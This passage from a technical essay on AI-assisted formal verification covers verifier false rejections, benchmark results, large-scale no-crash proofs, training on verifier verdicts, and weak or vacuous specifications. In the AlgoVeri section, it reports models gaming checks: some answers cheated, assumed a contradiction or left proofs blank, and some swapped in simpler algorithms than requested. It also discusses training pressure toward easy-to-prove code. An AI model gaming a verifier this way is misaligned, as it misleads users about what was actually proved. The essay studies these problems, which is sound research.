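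No run of the program reaches the state in the counterexample. For n = 7, the loop tests 2 and stops at i = 3 with `ret` still false. Tests would therefore find nothing wrong with the program or the invariant, and a model that treated the counterexample as a real bug might change correct code.

The invariant lacks an upper limit on i, so the published version adds (i − 1)² ≤ n. This holds at the start because 1 ≤ n. Each pass through the loop preserves it because the pass begins only if i² ≤ n, and afterwards i − 1 equals the old value of i. The new condition excludes the bad state, since 7² is more than 7. It is also why the program is right whenever it returns true from the loop. Any divisor d that the program has found satisfies d² ≤ n, so d is smaller than n, and n has a divisor other than 1 and itself.

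With both invariants, the program has 15 verification conditions, and automatic tools prove 14 of them. The last depends on the fact that n is prime exactly when no number from 2 up to its square root divides it. A person can prove the harder direction in one line. If n = a × b with 1 < a ≤ b, then a² ≤ n, so the loop would have tested a. The tools don't find this proof, even though the program is correct and its invariants are now strong enough.

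### Ways round a false rejection

Adding hints is the least intrusive remedy because it doesn't change the code that runs. The hints often have to justify a shortcut. One of Yu and Martins's tasks gives two arrays a and b, each sorted from largest to smallest, and asks for the largest distance j − i such that i ≤ j and a[i] ≤ b[j]. A fast program moves one index through each array and never checks most of the pairs. The verifier needs invariants that show why skipping those pairs is safe. One is that no valid pair whose right index the program has already passed has a larger distance than the best found so far. Another is that no left index the program has discarded can give a better pair later.

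If hints don't help, the model can write the program differently. Yu and Martins tested how much the way a program is written matters on 73 tasks. For each task, their system wrote four programs, one for each combination of arrays or lists with loops or recursion. The solver has to reason about index bounds for arrays, and about the structure of the data for lists. A recursive program often matches a recursive specification, while a loop needs an invariant that summarises what it has done so far.

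Of the 292 programs, 96 verified at first and 154 after the two repairs. At least one of the four versions verified for 49 of the 73 tasks. The most successful style alone verified 44, so trying all four added only five tasks. Some of that gain may come from having four attempts rather than from the differences in style. In the task with two sorted arrays, both array versions verified immediately and both list versions needed two repairs, which is unsurprising for a problem about arrays. The study is good evidence that a program's structure affects whether its proof succeeds, but it does not show that models should always prefer one style.

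A third remedy is to keep the program and move the failed condition from a solver to a proof assistant. This used to require translating the program into another language. Velvet, the verifier on which LeetProof is built, avoids the translation by combining both kinds of tool in a Lean library for programs with loops and changing variables. It generates verification conditions as ordinary Lean theorems, and a proof checked in Lean guarantees that they imply the program's correctness. Each condition goes first to solvers and Lean's own automation. A person or an AI prover can then write a Lean proof for any condition that remains unproved, such as the fact about square roots.

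What is left to prove can be small. In another example, LeetProof's program checks whether an array is a rotated sorted array, such as 4, 1, 2, 3. It counts the places where an element is followed by a smaller one, treating the first element as following the last, and returns true if there is at most one. The specification instead requires any two such places to be the same place. A person sees at once that these are equivalent, but one of the conditions left for an interactive proof is that if the set of such places has at most one member, any two of its members are the same.

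Feng and colleagues compared LeetProof with a system that used only Lean proofs, giving both the same budget on 50 programming problems. LeetProof produced significantly more fully proved solutions with either of two leading language models. Feng and colleagues also re-examined the programs for which LeetProof had proved only some conditions, and found that further interactive work could complete all the proofs, so these programs were correct and had been falsely rejected.

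As a last resort, a model can prove a weaker property. Instead of proving that a function sorts its input, for example, it might prove only that the function never reads outside the array. This guarantees much less, since a function that returns its input unchanged has the same property. But a weaker property may be the only kind that is feasible to prove for a large program, and some weak properties rule out the most dangerous faults.

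### What models can now prove

Published success rates come from quite different tasks. A model may have to repair a failed proof, prove given code correct, write both code and proof for a given specification, or write the specification as well. A model's score on one of these tasks is weak evidence of how well it would do on the others.

Judging by the figures from Yu and Martins, two repair attempts fixed 58 of the 196 programs that had failed at first. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 15 rounds of repair, and Gemini-3 Flash's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled between the first answer and the last. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, stopped improving after a few rounds. For such models, using the same amount of compute to start again with a fresh answer worked at least as well as continued repair.

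AI systems have quickly become better at proving that existing code is correct. DafnyBench removes the hints from working Dafny programs and asks a model to restore them. Bursuc and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Lean remained harder. Sosso and colleagues audited the Lean benchmark CLEVER and reported that Goedel-Code-Prover, a specialised system, proved 54.0% of the benchmark's programs, while general reasoning models proved at most 23.6%. GPT-5.2 had written the programs, and people had checked them.

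AlgoVeri tests code and proof together. It gives a model the specification of one of 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus or Lean, and each specification means the same thing in all three languages. Many of the algorithms depend on a property of a whole data structure, such as the balance of a red-black tree (a kind of search tree) after an insertion. Verifiers accepted the following numbers of solutions out of 77. The numbers in brackets exclude solutions that another language model judged to be cheating or to use an algorithm other than the one requested.

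| Model and budget | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 38 (33) | 11 (9) | 18 (9) |
| Gemini-3 Flash, 15 rounds | 43 (31) | 20 (19) | 7 (6) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 10 runs of 15 rounds | 34 (22) | 10 (8) | 20 (11) |

The models got stuck for different reasons in each language. In Dafny they usually wrote valid code and could work on the logic. In Verus they often wrote code that didn't parse, and in Lean they searched for proof steps and sometimes invented lemmas that didn't exist. Part of the difference in results between languages therefore reflects how proficient the models are in each language, and the results don't show that Dafny can prove more than Lean.

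These scores are lower than the ones Bursuc and colleagues reported in 2025, which were over 80% in Dafny and over 40% in Verus. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the many elementary tasks in the older benchmark. The Zhao results are also already dated, since stronger models have replaced all three in the table.

CLEVER's full version starts from an English description. The model writes a specification and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification, then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. In the original 2025 evaluation, no system completed more than 1 of the 161 tasks. Sosso and colleagues ran three agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and the best completed 59. The time limits differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but a longer limit alone can hardly explain such a large change.

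Even 59 understates what the agents could do, because some reference specifications are wrong and agents shouldn't match them. When Sosso and colleagues counted only tasks with sound premises, the agents' success rates for the whole process ranged from 75.2% to 96.2%. However, these rates depend partly on the agents' own judgment of whether their specifications are valid. The agents proved programs correct against the sound reference specifications for 67.9% to 92.3% of tasks.

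The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, proved only 29 of 142 Lean programs in tests by Amrollahi and colleagues. Their programs were different, but the tools probably matter as well. Sosso and colleagues let the model edit a Lean project, see the state of its proof and search Lean's mathematical library. In their preliminary tests, agents of this kind far outperformed specialised models that write a whole proof at once. A model that fails to prove a program may therefore succeed easily with better tools.

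### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025), a researcher at the software company Galois found that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a human "project manager". The project that Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026 worked on a very different scale and shows what a system can achieve by choosing a weaker property.

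Anthropic and Theorem used existing tests as the project's specifications. The tests came from Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that checks open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means running them on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each library has small test programs, called harnesses, that pass the inputs to it. Claude had to prove that a harness could not crash on any input smaller than 64 MB, whereas fuzzing shows only that it did not crash on the inputs tried.

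EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope as 239 entry points in 123 libraries. The property, as *Pre-QED* (2026) sets it out, is that the program:

- terminates normally,
- never violates memory safety, for instance by writing outside a buffer,
- and never fails an assertion.

A proof that the harness never fails must hold for every response the modelled operating system can give and for every memory layout. Some harnesses also assert something about the library's results, for example that decompressing compressed data returns the original, and the proof covers those assertions too. Other harnesses only check for crashes, so a library could pass them while returning wrong answers.

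The proofs concern programs compiled for RISC-V processors, so nobody had to rewrite the libraries in a language designed for verification. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq in total, with about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions. That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction. seL4 has 23 lines of proof per line of C, but a line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so the RISC-V proofs are much longer for the same amount of source code. Anthropic said the work took a few weeks.

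The limit on input size excludes some real faults. The overflow in Java's binary search appears only in arrays of more than about a billion elements, which would not fit into 64 MB. The limit can also make a proof easier, because any sum of up to 31 lengths below 64 MB fits into a signed 32-bit integer, so many additions cannot overflow. The other conditions are that the program runs in a single thread, contains all the code it needs in one file, and stays within a fixed amount of memory.

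Some failed proofs revealed real bugs, which Claude patched before proving the corrected code. Some of the 123 libraries were therefore proved free of crashes only after they were changed. OpenNET reports hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Anthropic released proofs for targets that needed no changes, along with specifications for targets that it could not prove. The unproved targets may contain bugs or be correct code that the verifier rejects.

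*Pre-QED* questions whether fuzz harnesses are a good environment for verification. A harness calls the library in one particular way, and the proof covers only that way, so it guarantees nothing for an application that calls the same functions in another order or from several threads. However, harnesses already existed for hundreds of projects, and a system that first required someone to specify each library might never have been started.

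OpenNET reports stronger results from the same project. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows its published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust, with a Verus proof that the interpreter follows the semantics of CPython, the standard implementation. The team tested this by running more than 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of them, and the differences were known edge cases.

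Other groups have since verified compiled programs with AI. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 30, 2026) presented a proof about the complete execution of a Linux program for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but far more common. Experts guided the models in that project. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, November 10, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents had proved the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions, in over three million lines of Lean. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the length as about 6.5 million lines and notes that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library.

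### Training on the verifier's verdicts

A verifier can also help improve a model, because it checks programs automatically and the model can be trained on the ones it accepts. Since the verifier is sound, every accepted program satisfies the property being checked, whereas a program that passes tests might still violate it.

Wilf and colleagues built *Propose, Solve, Verify* on this idea, using Verus. The method repeats four steps:

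1. A language model acting as proposer writes new specifications. It sees earlier ones labelled by difficulty, which the method estimates from how often the solver succeeded, and tries to write problems of a requested difficulty.
2. Another model, the solver, writes several programs with proof hints for each specification.
3. Verus checks every answer.
4. The solver trains on the accepted answers, and the cycle starts again.

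On three benchmarks, Wilf and colleagues found that the trained model's first answer was accepted up to 9.6 times as often as first answers from the methods they compared it to. Because no success rate can exceed 100%, the weakest baseline in that comparison must have had a rate of at most about 10%, so the large ratio partly reflects a low starting point. Performance rose with more proposed problems and more rounds of training. Wilf and colleagues also removed the verifier and the difficulty labels in turn, and found that both were essential.

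They train only on accepted answers because of false rejections. A common form of reinforcement learning samples several answers to one problem, gives each a reward and subtracts the group's average. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely. Suppose a model writes four answers, of which two are correct, and the verifier accepts only one of these:

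| Answer | Verdict | Reward | Reward minus average | With a complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | Accepted | 1 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| B, correct | Rejected | 0 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| C, wrong | Rejected | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| D, wrong | Rejected | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

Answer B receives the same penalty as the two wrong answers, although a complete verifier would have rewarded it as much as answer A. As models improve, a growing share of the penalties goes to correct programs, so the problem gets worse unless the verifier improves too.

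Training only on accepted answers means copying A and ignoring B, C and D. It never directly lowers the probability of B, whose code may have much in common with A's, but it can do so indirectly because the probabilities add up to 1. If training raises A from 25% to 40%, the other three together fall from 75% to 60%. If they fall equally, B, though correct, drops from 25% to 20%, the same as the wrong answers.

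For a small update on fresh samples, the two methods favour the same answers on average, because subtracting the group's average only reduces the update's random variation. The methods differ more when there are few samples, or when a trainer reuses the same samples for many updates and repeatedly makes one correct program less likely. Wilf and colleagues' choice is a sensible precaution against noisy penalties, but it cannot remove the preference for programs that the verifier happens to accept.

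A trainer who wants to use negative examples could penalise only answers that have a confirmed counterexample. If tests refute C and D, the trainer can compare them with A and leave B out. The trainer could also run a stronger prover on B, which might verify it and provide a second positive example. Both options take more computation than a single run of the verifier.

False rejections also affect the proposer. If the solver writes correct programs for a specification but Verus can't prove them, the problem looks as hard as one the solver can't program. The difficulty labels then partly measure how hard the programs are for Verus to prove, and a proposer that avoids problems that look impossible may leave out whole classes of useful code.

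### Easy to prove, or fast and readable

All this suggests that training could teach a model to write code that is easy to prove at the expense of other qualities. A functional specification doesn't cover speed, for example. The primality program keeps looping after it finds a divisor, and a version that stopped there would also meet the specification. If the slower version is even slightly easier to prove, a system that rewards acceptance will favour it.

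The best evidence that models make such choices comes from AlgoVeri, in which Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes proved a simpler algorithm than the one they had to write. For union-find, a data structure that tracks which objects belong to the same group, the models left out path compression, the step that shortens its chains of links so that later searches are faster. The result was correct but potentially much slower.

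The difference between the two numbers in each cell of the AlgoVeri table includes both this effect and answers that assumed a contradiction or left part of the proof blank, which is a fault in the checking, not a matter of style. The judge was also a language model, which may have wrongly accepted some answers and wrongly rejected others. LeetProof seems designed to prevent a similar problem. It uses a language model to check that each program uses loops, since a purely functional program would avoid having to find invariants.

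Neither study trained a model on a verifier's verdicts. They show that models under pressure to satisfy a verifier sometimes write code that is easier to verify. This is a reason to expect training to strengthen the tendency, but weak evidence of how much. A direct test would train one model on acceptance and another on acceptance plus running time, then compare the speed and readability of their programs on the same specifications. Wilf and colleagues' main results are counts of accepted programs, so they can't show whether training has this effect.

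The effect need not always be harmful. A clear loop with a simple invariant may be easier for people to read and for solvers to check. Yu and Martins's results also don't suggest that verification always favours slow programs, since the fast two-index program in their example verified without repair. However, a short function can become harder to read if it is surrounded by pages of hints.

Designers can counter the pressure by rewarding speed separately, or by asking for a particular algorithm and checking that they got it. They can also use program refinement, in which the model first proves a simple version correct, then proves that a faster version gives the same results. This takes a second proof, but the simple version, already proved correct, serves as the specification for the fast one. Better provers should help too, because the penalty for writing fast code shrinks as more fast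 code becomes provable. Anthropic and Theorem's project is somewhat encouraging, because those libraries were not written for a verifier and Claude proved many of them without changing the code.

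## Proved specifications that miss what was intended

A sound verifier checks a program against its specification, so it cannot detect a mistake in the specification itself. In the earlier definition of soundness, Y is the set of programs that meet the specification and Z is the set that the verifier accepts. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu et al., 2025) adds a set U of programs that do what the user wants. Soundness guarantees that every accepted program meets the specification (Z ⊆ Y), but not that every program meeting the specification does what the user wants (Y ⊆ U). No tool can test directly whether a program belongs to U, because U exists only in the user's mind.

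### One function, several specifications

Take the function that should return the largest number in a non-empty list, and suppose a model writes a program that ignores the list and returns 0. Whether the verifier accepts it depends on the postcondition:

- **No postcondition.** The verifier checks only that the program terminates and does nothing illegal, such as reading outside the list. It accepts.
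- **An irrelevant postcondition:** "the list has at least one element". This repeats the precondition and doesn't mention the result. The verifier accepts.
- **A postcondition that is too weak:** "the result is at least zero". The verifier accepts, although for the list 5, 3, 7 the program returns 0 instead of 7.
- **An adequate postcondition:** "no element is larger than the result, and some element equals it". The verifier rejects the program.

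The specification "the result is at least zero" is too weak for some lists and too strong for others. For the list −3, −1, the right answer is −1, which violates it. So the verifier accepts the useless program and rejects a correct one. This isn't a false rejection in the usual sense, because the correct program doesn't meet the specification.

A specification can be so strong that it contradicts itself. If the result must equal some element and be larger than every element, no program can meet the specification. The author will probably notice, since every proof fails. A contradictory precondition is more dangerous because the verifier accepts any program. If the list must be empty and have at least one element, for example, there are no inputs to check. A precondition that is merely too narrow can also hide a bug. If it requires every element to be at least zero, the faulty program that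 starts `max` at zero can be proved correct.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, turn these cases into definitions. Let A(x) be the set of outputs that the specification allows for a permitted input x. The specification is:

- strong if permitted inputs exist and A(x) has exactly one member for each of them,
- weak if A(x) has more than one member for some x,
- infeasible if A(x) is empty for some x,
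- vacuous if there are no permitted inputs.

For the list 5, 3, 7, the adequate postcondition allows only 7, while "at least zero" allows 0, 1, 2 and so on. The definitions of strong and weak specifications do not depend on what the user wants. "The result is the smallest element" is strong, but it is wrong when the user wants the largest. "Return any position where the key occurs" is weak because it can allow several answers, yet it may be what the user needs.

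Weak specifications also occur in large verified systems. Silva and colleagues recount that researchers disabled the code that prevents duplicate execution of requests in IronFleet, a verified distributed system. The altered system still verified, because nobody had specified that each request should take effect only once. Sometimes a whole component has no specification, as with the archive parser of lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean.

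### What an acceptance rate of 99.1% meant

In November 2026, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often accepted programs come with a meaningful specification. They reran a pipeline that Li and colleagues had published in 2025, in which a language model writes Dafny code and Dafny compiles it into Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they generated ten programs for each problem in three sets of exercises and checked the results at three levels:

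| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Level 1: Dafny accepts the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Level 2: accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Level 3: accepted programs whose postcondition uses a definition from the specification file | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The likely reason is the example in the pipeline's prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied unchanged. It shows a method without a postcondition, followed by a few expected results. Dafny assumes those results during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Dafny had therefore proved little more about most of the accepted programs than that they terminate and perform no illegal operation. The code was usually fine, and 92.6% of the HumanEval programs passed that benchmark's basic tests. But Dafny's acceptance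 added almost nothing to what the tests had shown.

Vempaty and colleagues stress that the level 3 figures need care. A specification that does not refer to the specification file is not necessarily empty. For a function that doubles a number, the postcondition "the result equals 2x" is complete, yet it fails level 3 because it uses no separate definition. A postcondition can also pass level 3 by naming a definition that is always true. The level 2 figures do not depend on separate definitions and are still poor, since about nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition. However, they cover only one model with one prompt, and a prompt that asked for postconditions might have given very different numbers. *Path2Spec* (2026) reran an earlier tool for Java and also found that many of its verified specifications had no postcondition or only "ensures true".

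Vempaty and colleagues also tested VCG, their own pipeline, which enforces level 3 on every component it certifies. On one benchmark, 124 of its 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11.5%) still failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. Possible causes include weak specifications, the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code that connects each program to its tests, and mistakes in the tests. The researchers don't report how many failures each cause produced.

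Hidden tests also don't detect a poor specification when the program happens to be right, so a program can easily be both proved and tested and still have a specification that nobody should rely on. Of the 1,316 verified programs on the second benchmark that passed the tests, only 535 (40.7%) had a specification that passed the benchmark's specification checks. Some of the other 781 specifications may be harmless, because the checks require a precondition equivalent to the reference precondition and so reject a specification even when the program is proved correct for more inputs than the reference requires.

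### Running a postcondition on good and bad outputs

That benchmark is *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,006 competitive-programming problems with specifications, Rust code and Verus proofs. Xie and colleagues built a tool called Post2Exe to test the postconditions. It translates a postcondition into a program that checks whether the postcondition allows a given input-output pair. A good postcondition should allow the outputs of a correct program and reject wrong ones. They obtained wrong outputs by running deliberately broken versions of the correct program and by altering correct outputs. The median problem has about 270 correct input-output pairs and 2,610 incorrect ones.

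One problem in the benchmark asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The original postcondition allowed the answer −9, −8 because it did not require each position to be at least −1. Post2Exe exposed 60 postconditions that were too weak, including this one, among the 854 it could translate. Experts read the 152 it could not translate, many of which used quantifiers over unbounded ranges, and found 13 more. These checks and earlier reviews led to corrections in 132 specifications, 13.1% of the benchmark, although an AI agent and human experts had written them carefully.

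The method misses a fault if none of the bad outputs triggers it. It also works less often on harder problems. On LeetCode problems, Post2Exe could not translate 5.3% of the easy postconditions and 18.0% of the hard ones. Its main limitation is that it needs a trusted program to supply the right answers, which benchmarks have but a user who asks a model for new software does not.

With a reference available, the method can catch faults that proofs and ordinary tests cannot. When Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the problem about first and last positions, it wrote a correct program and proved the postcondition that the result has length two. Verus accepted the proof and the program passed every test, but the checks on the specification failed.

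### Changing the program to test the specification

Mutation testing can look for weaknesses in a specification without a reference. A tool makes a small change to a verified program, such as deleting a statement, and runs the verifier again. If the changed program, called a mutant, still verifies, the specification may be too weak to rule out the change.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) describes a method that returns the elements two arrays have in common. Its postcondition requires every element of the result to be in both arrays. If the statement that adds elements to the result is deleted, the method always returns an empty list but still verifies. The postcondition should say "if and only if" where it says "implies". The researchers' tool makes 40 kinds of change to programs. They ran it on 794 Dafny programs, examined by hand 284 of the altered programs that still verified,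 and found five weak specifications.

A surviving mutant can be a false alarm, because some changes don't affect what a program does. Ji (2023), in *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, used existing test suites to help decide which surviving mutants mattered. Ji confirmed 13 gaps this way in the specifications of the Diem payment network and 21 in those of Amazon's implementation of TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic.

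Mutation testing can also miss a weak specification because the verifier is incomplete. A mutant may still meet the specification but fail to verify because the old loop invariants no longer fit the changed code. The tool then counts the failure as evidence that the specification is strong.

Silva and colleagues remove the false alarms by running the original program and the mutant on the same inputs. If both verify and their outputs differ on a permitted input, the specification allows both answers, so it is certainly weak. The mutant and the input form a certificate that anyone can check with Dafny. One method in their data computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462, while a mutant that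 always returns 0 also verifies.

### Proving the specification and the program equivalent

A verifier can also prove that a specification is strong. In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) use Dafny to try to prove that any value satisfying the postcondition equals the program's output. Suppose a function returns the larger of a and b, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least a. For a = 1 and b = 2, the value 5 satisfies the postcondition but the program returns 2, so the proof fails.

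When Zeng and colleagues applied this check to three earlier benchmarks, 76%, 61% and 43% of the specifications passed. The rest are not all weak, because Dafny can fail to prove a true equivalence. Silva and colleagues found that a strong specification for a method that squares every element of an array fails the check only because its encoding loses a fact about memory. Their version of the check calls the program twice on the same input and uses Dafny to try to prove that the results agree. Dafny uses only the postcondition for each call, so a proof means that the postcondition determines the output.

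Silva and colleagues used both kinds of certificate to classify the specifications of 3,910 Dafny methods, 587 as strong and 3,323 as weak. Most came from VeriEquivBench, where a language model had written a strong version and a deliberately weak version of each specification, so the totals do not show how common weak specifications are in general. However, in files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were actually weak.

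A specification can be equivalent to the program and still be wrong. The earlier faulty program that starts `max` at zero meets the postcondition "the result is the larger of zero and the largest element". This specification is strong, and mutation testing finds no gap, but it contains the same mistake as the program. A model can easily produce such a pair if it derives the specification from its own code. Zeng and colleagues saw something similar when they asked models to write both. The best model, GPT-5, produced equivalent pairs for only 2.65% of a set of new problems, and these pairs often solved a simpler problem than the one the user had posed.

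### Comparing the specification with the request

A check has to involve the user's request to catch a mistake that the program and specification share. *Clover* (2023) compares the code, its formal annotations (the precondition and postcondition) and an English description. Dafny checks the code against the annotations. In five further checks, GPT-4 tries to recreate one of the three from another, and the system compares the result with the original. It compares programs by running them on five inputs, annotations by asking Dafny to prove them equivalent, and descriptions by asking GPT-4 whether they mean the same. For example, if the annotations require only that the result is at least zero, GPT-4 has little chance of recreating a program that finds the maximum from them.

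*Clover* accepted the correct versions of 45 of 60 textbook programs (75%) when it ran each check once, and 52 (87%) when each check had ten chances to pass. It rejected all four faulty versions of every program. On an outside benchmark, it rejected 9 of the 33 examples within its scope, and 6 of those 9 were faulty.

These results are impressive, but the programs were small and the faulty versions were artificial. The comparison of descriptions is the weakest part, because GPT-4 often overlooked information that appeared in only one description. Stanford AI Lab's blog post *Clover* describes the idea as reducing correctness to consistency. Consistency is easier to check but doesn't guarantee correctness. If the English description omits a requirement, the code and annotations can omit it too and pass all six checks.

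Councilman and colleagues instead ask the user to confirm the specification. Their system, Astrogator, verifies programs in Ansible, a language for configuring servers. It represents the task in a formal query language that reads much like English, so a user who doesn't know Ansible can check whether the query matches the request. A knowledge base supplies details such as the name of a software package on each operating system.

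They tested Astrogator on 1,260 programs that six language models had written for 21 tasks, and used tests to decide which were correct:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 277 | 57 |
| Incorrect programs | 70 | 856 |

Astrogator accepted 83% of the correct programs and rejected 92% of the incorrect ones. This raised the share of correct programs from 27% overall to 80% among those it accepted, but a fifth of the accepted programs were still incorrect.

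Most of the 70 incorrect programs were accepted because the query left something unspecified. In 61 cases the program would work under an extra assumption that didn't hold in the tests, for example that a certain user account exists. Astrogator's output lists these assumptions, so an attentive user could object. Another seven programs did more than the user asked. One task was to create a file if it did not already exist, and some programs overwrote the existing file, which the query did not forbid.

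Some of the 57 rejections occurred because the specification was too strong. For a task that sets an environment variable, the knowledge base required the line `LC_ALL=C`. The line `LC_ALL="C"` works equally well, but Astrogator rejected the 22 correct programs that did not match the required form.

Councilman and colleagues wrote the queries for this test by hand, so the figures measure how well the verifier works with a good query. They don't measure how often a model would write the right query or how often a user would notice a wrong one.

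### Which gap AI is closing faster

An AI system that writes verified code may fail to prove something true, which leaves a correct program in Y but outside Z. It may also prove the wrong thing, which puts an accepted program outside U.

On VeriContest, the first gap has narrowed quickly. Xie and colleagues gave models the specification and the code and asked for a proof. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, did best, succeeding on 13.8% of first attempts. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (October 2026) translated the specifications and code into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems. The run took about 35 hours, and the median proof cost $1.20.

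The two results are not directly comparable, because Opus 5.5 could test and revise its proofs, while GPT-5.5 had a single attempt. When Xie and colleagues allowed GPT-5.5 ten rounds of repair on a sample of 200 problems, it reached 48.5%. The change of tool explains little of the difference, however. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it failed on only one. A more serious limitation is that VeriContest's makers kept only problems for which they could find a proof within a limited time, and discarded 354 others.

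No comparable before-and-after measurement exists for specifications. GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification for 57% of the problems from their English descriptions, so in the spring it was much better at specifications than at proofs. Syntax errors caused 72% of its failures, and newer models probably make fewer. The agents that Sosso and colleagues tested on CLEVER also wrote many valid specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues had agents restate 239 specifications in a new notation, and checks found none that had become wrong or weaker. But those agents started from formal specifications, so they did not have to work out what was intended.

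The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI is quickly closing the gap between what is true of a program and what can be proved about it, at least for short programs. It also suggests that models are getting better at writing specifications, but it doesn't show how fast. There is good reason to expect slower progress on specifications, because a model can learn to write proofs from the verifier's feedback, but only the user can judge whether the specification for a new request is right.

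Better provers will help with part of the second gap. They can complete more equivalence proofs and repair the invariants of mutants that would otherwise fail to verify, so fewer weak specifications will go unnoticed. Neither improvement helps when a strong specification describes the wrong behaviour. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* argues that formal verification moves the burden of precision from the program to the specification, and that the specification for a messy real-world application is often harder to write than the program. AI can help by drafting specifications and finding inputs on which two readings of a request differ, but someone still has to decide which reading is right.

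## What must be trusted when a certificate is checked

Even when a specification is right, the recipient of a program needs a reason to believe the program meets it. The producer may be careless or dishonest. If the producer is a language model, probably nobody has inspected the reasoning behind its code. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) addresses this problem with proof-carrying code, in which the producer sends a proof along with the program.

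### Proof-carrying code

The consumer, such as an operating system, first publishes a safety policy with three parts: a procedure that turns any program into a verification condition, the axioms that a proof may use, and a precondition describing how the consumer will call the program. The producer derives the verification condition for its program, proves it, and sends the program with the proof. The consumer derives the condition again from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes it.

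In one of Necula and Lee's examples, an operating system keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both words of its own entry, but may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. Suppose the program tests the tag and, if it is not zero, adds 1 to the data word. The verification condition is then that, in every state satisfying the precondition, the policy permits both reads, and permits the write if the tag is not zero. This follows almost immediately from the policy.

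If an attacker deletes the test, the consumer's condition becomes stronger, because the policy would have to permit the write whatever the tag is. The enclosed proof does not establish that, so the consumer rejects the program. If a change to the program leaves the condition provable by the enclosed proof, the program is still safe. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* contrasts this with a digital signature, which shows only who produced the code, and even trusted people make mistakes.

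Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C. They tested it on four packet filters written by hand in assembly language, and checking each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. After that, the filters needed no run-time checks and ran about ten times as fast as interpreted ones. For one filter, the time saved made up for the checking time after 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on their network. BCF divides the work in the same way for eBPF.

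The method suits AI systems because a proof that passes the check gives the same guarantee however it was found, even if the model guessed, tried thousands of candidates or misunderstood its own program. The consumer doesn't have to work out whether the model was trying to deceive anyone. But the guarantee is only that the code meets the policy, so a safe packet filter may still select the wrong packets.

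*Proof-Carrying Code Completions* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) applies the idea to coding assistants. The user chooses a safety property, such as "no file path contains `..`", from a list once instead of writing a specification for every task. Functions that access the file system then get matching preconditions, which the researchers wrote by hand in their prototype, and the model must prove that each call satisfies them. In their one case study, GPT-4 wrote a function that appends a file name to a fixed directory. Its Python version accepted names such as `../../etc/passwd`, which lead out of the directory. Its Dafny version verified on the first attempt and cost about 11 cents.

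The Dafny version passed because GPT-4 gave the function a precondition that excludes such names. The caller must then satisfy that precondition, so a name that comes from an unverified program still has to be tested at run time. A contradictory precondition would have made the proof worthless, and Kamran and colleagues checked for that separately. The user also has to run Dafny and Z3, which are far larger than five pages of C.

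### Five forms of certificate

Certificates differ in how much of the proof they contain, and so in how much the recipient's tools still have to do:

| Certificate | Who checks it | Cost of checking | Must the recipient trust a solver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof | A proof kernel or similar small checker | One pass through the proof, which may have millions of lines | No |
| Solver's refutation | A small checker for that proof format | One pass, sometimes through gigabytes | No |
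| Annotated program | The verifier, run again | A full verification run | Yes |
| Verification witness | A separate validator | Some new proof search | Usually, but not the producer's |
| Certificate for a single run | A validator for that specification | A check after every run | No |

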